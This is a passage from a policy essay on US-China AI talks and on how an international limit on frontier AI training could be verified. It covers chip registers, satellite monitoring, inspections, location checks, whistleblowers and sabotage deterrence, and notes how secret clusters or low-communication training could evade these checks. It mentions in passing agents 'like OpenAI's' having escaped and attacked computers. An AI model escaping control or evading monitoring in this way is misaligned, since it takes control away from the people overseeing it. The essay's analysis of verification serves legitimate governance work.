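The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has promised to slow down. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former US officials thought talks would be useful even without a deal, because they would give Washington some insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

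On September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that negotiators kept chip export controls out of it. The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials are an unusual choice for discussing loss of control over AI, but they are the ones who could negotiate limits on AI in exchange for chips if the two governments wanted to.

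Trump expected little from the state visit that followed. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said of AI, adding that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two sides still agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on September 26.

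The two governments' announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one is about "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one about AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The difference is harmless here, but a treaty on superintelligence would need a definition that meant the same in both languages.

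Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had said in public who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

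Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be almost impossible to verify, since nobody outside an army can see whether an officer considered a decision or only approved it.

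Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left unresolved. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

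The alert channel could help if agents like OpenAI's escaped again and attacked Chinese computers, because a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an American operation. But neither side gives up any capability by joining it, so their agreement to it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation was possible. Events since then have fitted that forecast.

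### Governments in the middle

Other governments have asked for more than the two leading powers are willing to accept. On September 21, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

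*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The signatories therefore govern few of the companies they want to control. One signatory, the Netherlands, still has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could make sales of new machines conditional on inspections. So far it has used its export rules mainly to support American policy towards China.

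Two days later, Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to set common testing standards, work out how to verify what models can do, and agree not to let AI build biological weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming technology cliques and urged them to promote open-source models. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution, so the Council can't impose a limit on either.

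Chinese diplomats sound more open to international rules than American diplomats do. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But China is behind, so rules that slowed the leader would suit it anyway. A better test of its openness would be whether it accepted foreign inspectors.

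On November 9, France gathered a different group in Paris, where six governments and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a declaration. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, nor were Google and Meta.

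The declaration could have some effect without American support, because companies can share test results even if their government won't sign a treaty. If evaluators in several countries learn to measure the same capability in the same way, a later agreement could use their method. But the obligation to comply is only as strong as the national standards, and the US government has set no binding ones.

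The UK plans to make AI central to the G20 when it takes over the presidency in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so the G20 is one of the few forums where the middle powers could put a specific proposal to both.

### Counting chips

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 operations, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. One chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a banned run would need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

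If algorithms became three times as efficient, about 9,600 chips could train an equally capable model, and the run would use only a third of the permitted operations. The table continues the calculation, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of servers and cooling. The last two columns give the time it takes to reach each level of efficiency, first at today's pace and then in the fast version of the growth model:

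| Algorithms | Chips needed | Power | At today's pace | At r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as now | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | now | now |
| 3 times | 9,600 | 13 megawatts | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 15 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 times | 29 | 40 kilowatts | 45 months | 10 months |

Twenty-nine H100s would have cost about $900,000 in 2025 and would fit in a small room. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because many advances in algorithms help much less at small scale. But the trend is clear, and it is a serious problem for any agreement meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, because checks on chips are least effective when software is improving fastest.

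Negotiators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they would have to know how efficient the world's best algorithms are, and one of the parties may be keeping those secret. MIRI proposes slowing efficiency research itself, which would address the cause, but a few people at a whiteboard are much harder to find than a data centre.

A country that trained a strong model in secret would still need large numbers of chips to run millions of copies of it as researchers. If research depends as heavily on compute as sceptics believe, a small hidden cluster couldn't sustain an intelligence explosion. Evidence of a strong compute bottleneck would therefore suggest both that compliance is easier to verify and that governments would have more time to respond.

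### Seven ways to catch a cheat

No single method would be enough. The main ones are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | How many chips each buyer has | Suppliers have records; no shared register |
| Satellites and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Foreign inspectors | What is installed at a known site | Routine for nuclear sites, not for AI |
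| Location checks by chips | Whether chips have moved | Early commercial software |
| Devices on chips and networks | What the chips are computing | Designs and prototypes |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, false reports | Some national protection; no international channel |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret projects and plans | In use |

A register of AI chips would naturally start with supply records, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. But a register of five million chips that was 99% accurate could leave out 50,000, more than enough for the forbidden run. It would also have to include chips from China's own factories, which foreign suppliers' records don't cover.

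Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, electrical substations and construction. Epoch AI already tracks the largest American data centres this way, with help from building permits. A 40-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 13-megawatt one looks much like any other data centre. Photographs also can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

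Inspectors on site could do better. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would then have to show that the snapshots came from permitted training. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a site secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however big the site was. This works only at sites the inspectors know about, so the other methods are still needed to find the rest.

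Inspections also expose secrets. A company would be unlikely to let a rival's government read its training code, and a state would worry that inspectors were choosing targets. One solution is a computer, trusted by both sides, that repeats a sample of the work and reports only whether it matches the declaration. Engineers would have to build it so that both countries were convinced it had no hidden functions.

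Checking a chip's location is easier. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A chip in Beijing could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore, so its owner could not pass it off as being there. In late 2025 Nvidia said it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Optional software is useful against smugglers but won't stop a government that wants to cheat and has physical control of the chip.

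Devices that monitor the computation itself would be much more valuable but are further from ready. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

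Even a monitoring device that worked would be hard for rival states to trust. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any. If one side built a monitoring device, the other would have the same suspicion, so both would probably have to design it together and inspect random samples from the factory.

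Devices on network cables could help detect training, because chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips serving customers exchange less. But better algorithms weaken this check too. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training producing answers.

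Staff could expose a secret project that breaks an agreement, and better algorithms can't easily replace them. Suppose a project employs 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. With 50 people, it falls to 22%. Automated research may remove this safeguard by reducing the number of people who have to know. These estimates are optimistic for a country where informants risk prison. They also assume that staff act independently, which people who share the same loyalties and fears don't.

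Intelligence agencies would fill some of the gaps, as they did when the United States and its allies revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009. Spies can find unregistered projects. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without losing its source, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe the government's claim.

Combining methods helps a lot if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 88%. In a fast transition, though, the time it takes to detect a violation matters as much as the probability of detecting it. A ban with annual inspections could work if r is 0.7, but if r is 2, a country that started cheating the day after an inspection could finish ten doublings before the next one.

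### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Some strategists think states could restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival came close to dominating the world with it. Each side would expect this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could escalate to attacking power plants and data centres.

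The idea requires neither trust nor a signed agreement, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is an easy target. It would also make a lead less valuable, lowering V in the game above. An American president who expected China to wreck any attempt at superintelligence would have more reason to negotiate.

But a threat to attack works only if the attacker can tell when to carry it out, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Everybody can recognise a nuclear strike, but there is no agreed sign that a company is close to superintelligence. METR's estimate for Anthropic was highly uncertain even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

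Waiting for better evidence could be fatal in the fast case, because at r = 2 the last seven of ten doublings take little more than three months. A state would therefore have to strike early, on weak evidence, and might bomb a data centre whose owner had done nothing unusual.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would achieve much, partly because the attacked country could recover (*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, 2025). The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI model would be harder to destroy than a centrifuge, because a company can keep copies in many places and run them on new chips if the old ones are ruined.

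Threats of sabotage could also undermine inspections. Inspectors need a full list of a country's data centres, but a country that fears attack has good reason to bury them, spread them out and keep their locations secret. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour transparency between rivals and want states to build data centres far from cities to limit escalation. That would help, but a government would have to be very confident in its rival's restraint before handing over a list that could be used to choose targets.

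MAIM is best seen as a description of what might happen if diplomacy failed. Each country can already attack the other's infrastructure, and its leaders would be tempted to do so if they believed the other was about to gain permanent control. That is a strong reason to agree in advance on what each side would treat as crossing a line.

### Open-weight models

A limit on the leading companies achieves much less if others soon publish equally capable models. Raschka calculates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months, while IFP calculates that they have historically trailed by about eight. If governments had frozen the frontier at a level they considered just about safe, anyone could have downloaded a model at that level within a year. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards or continue training the model themselves.

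If open-weight models were three months behind the frontier, an agreement that stopped only frontier companies would protect people for just three months. After that, it would hold back only the companies that evaluators can monitor most closely.

If the leaders stopped, the followers might slow down too. Some of them train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, and all of them learn from seeing what works. This help would gradually run out. It is unknown how much of the followers' progress depends on it, but a short pause in frontier releases would provide useful evidence.

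An effective limit would have to cover publishing models as well as training them, which China would find harder to accept than the United States would. Beijing uses open-source AI to win over other countries (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and Fu recommended it to the Security Council. Many other countries would also object, since open models let them use advanced AI without depending on an American company. Negotiators could meet some of these objections by allowing publication of any model that tests below a set threshold, and by giving countries that accept the rules supervised access to stronger models.

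An agreement would achieve less if governments reached it only after a model capable of automating AI research could be downloaded, because they could no longer control who had the software. They could still control the large clusters needed to run it at scale, so the agreement's value would depend almost entirely on how well they controlled chips.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

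Nuclear history is encouraging on one point, because bitter rivals have accepted limits and checked each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. They had failed to agree on inspections for underground tests, because the Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and both kept testing underground.

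A first AI agreement might look similar. It could limit very large training runs and data centres, which satellites and supply records can reveal, and leave research on algorithms unrestricted. That would be worth having if progress depends mainly on compute, but in a software-driven explosion the agreement would permit the dangerous research.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests a useful way to set limits, which is to make cheating slow enough for others to respond, even if it remains possible. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, so that producing enough uranium for a bomb would take at least a year instead of two or three months. An AI agreement could likewise limit how many chips a country may connect in one place. But unlike enriching uranium, reaching a given level of AI capability becomes three times easier every seven months, so an AI agreement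 would need frequent revision to leave others the same amount of time to respond.

AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons for several other reasons. Warheads have almost no civilian use, whereas the chips that run frontier models also serve hospitals, banks and other customers. Private companies, rather than states, own frontier models. The superpowers could also tolerate small imbalances in warheads, because a few more made no difference to a country that could already destroy its enemy. In a fast transition, a small lead in AI could become a large one within months.

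Biological weapons are a closer comparison for software, but the attempt to ban them is a worse precedent. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspections, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens for weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A ban on self-improving AI that relied on promises alone would encourage states to break it secretly in the same way.

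The most useful lesson may be that experts can develop verification methods long before governments want a treaty. In 1976, scientists from several countries began working together on detecting nuclear tests with seismometers. They tested a global network for two decades, so the method was ready when negotiators concluded a comprehensive test ban in 1996. From 2007, Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, using a device that confirmed what was in a container without revealing the weapon's design. Norway's prime minister was listed first among the signatories of the September call, any of whom could run an equivalent exercise for AI. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a real data centre, and another would try to find it with the methods above. If the inspectors kept failing, governments would learn that a treaty needed better tools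 or a lower limit before they relied on it.
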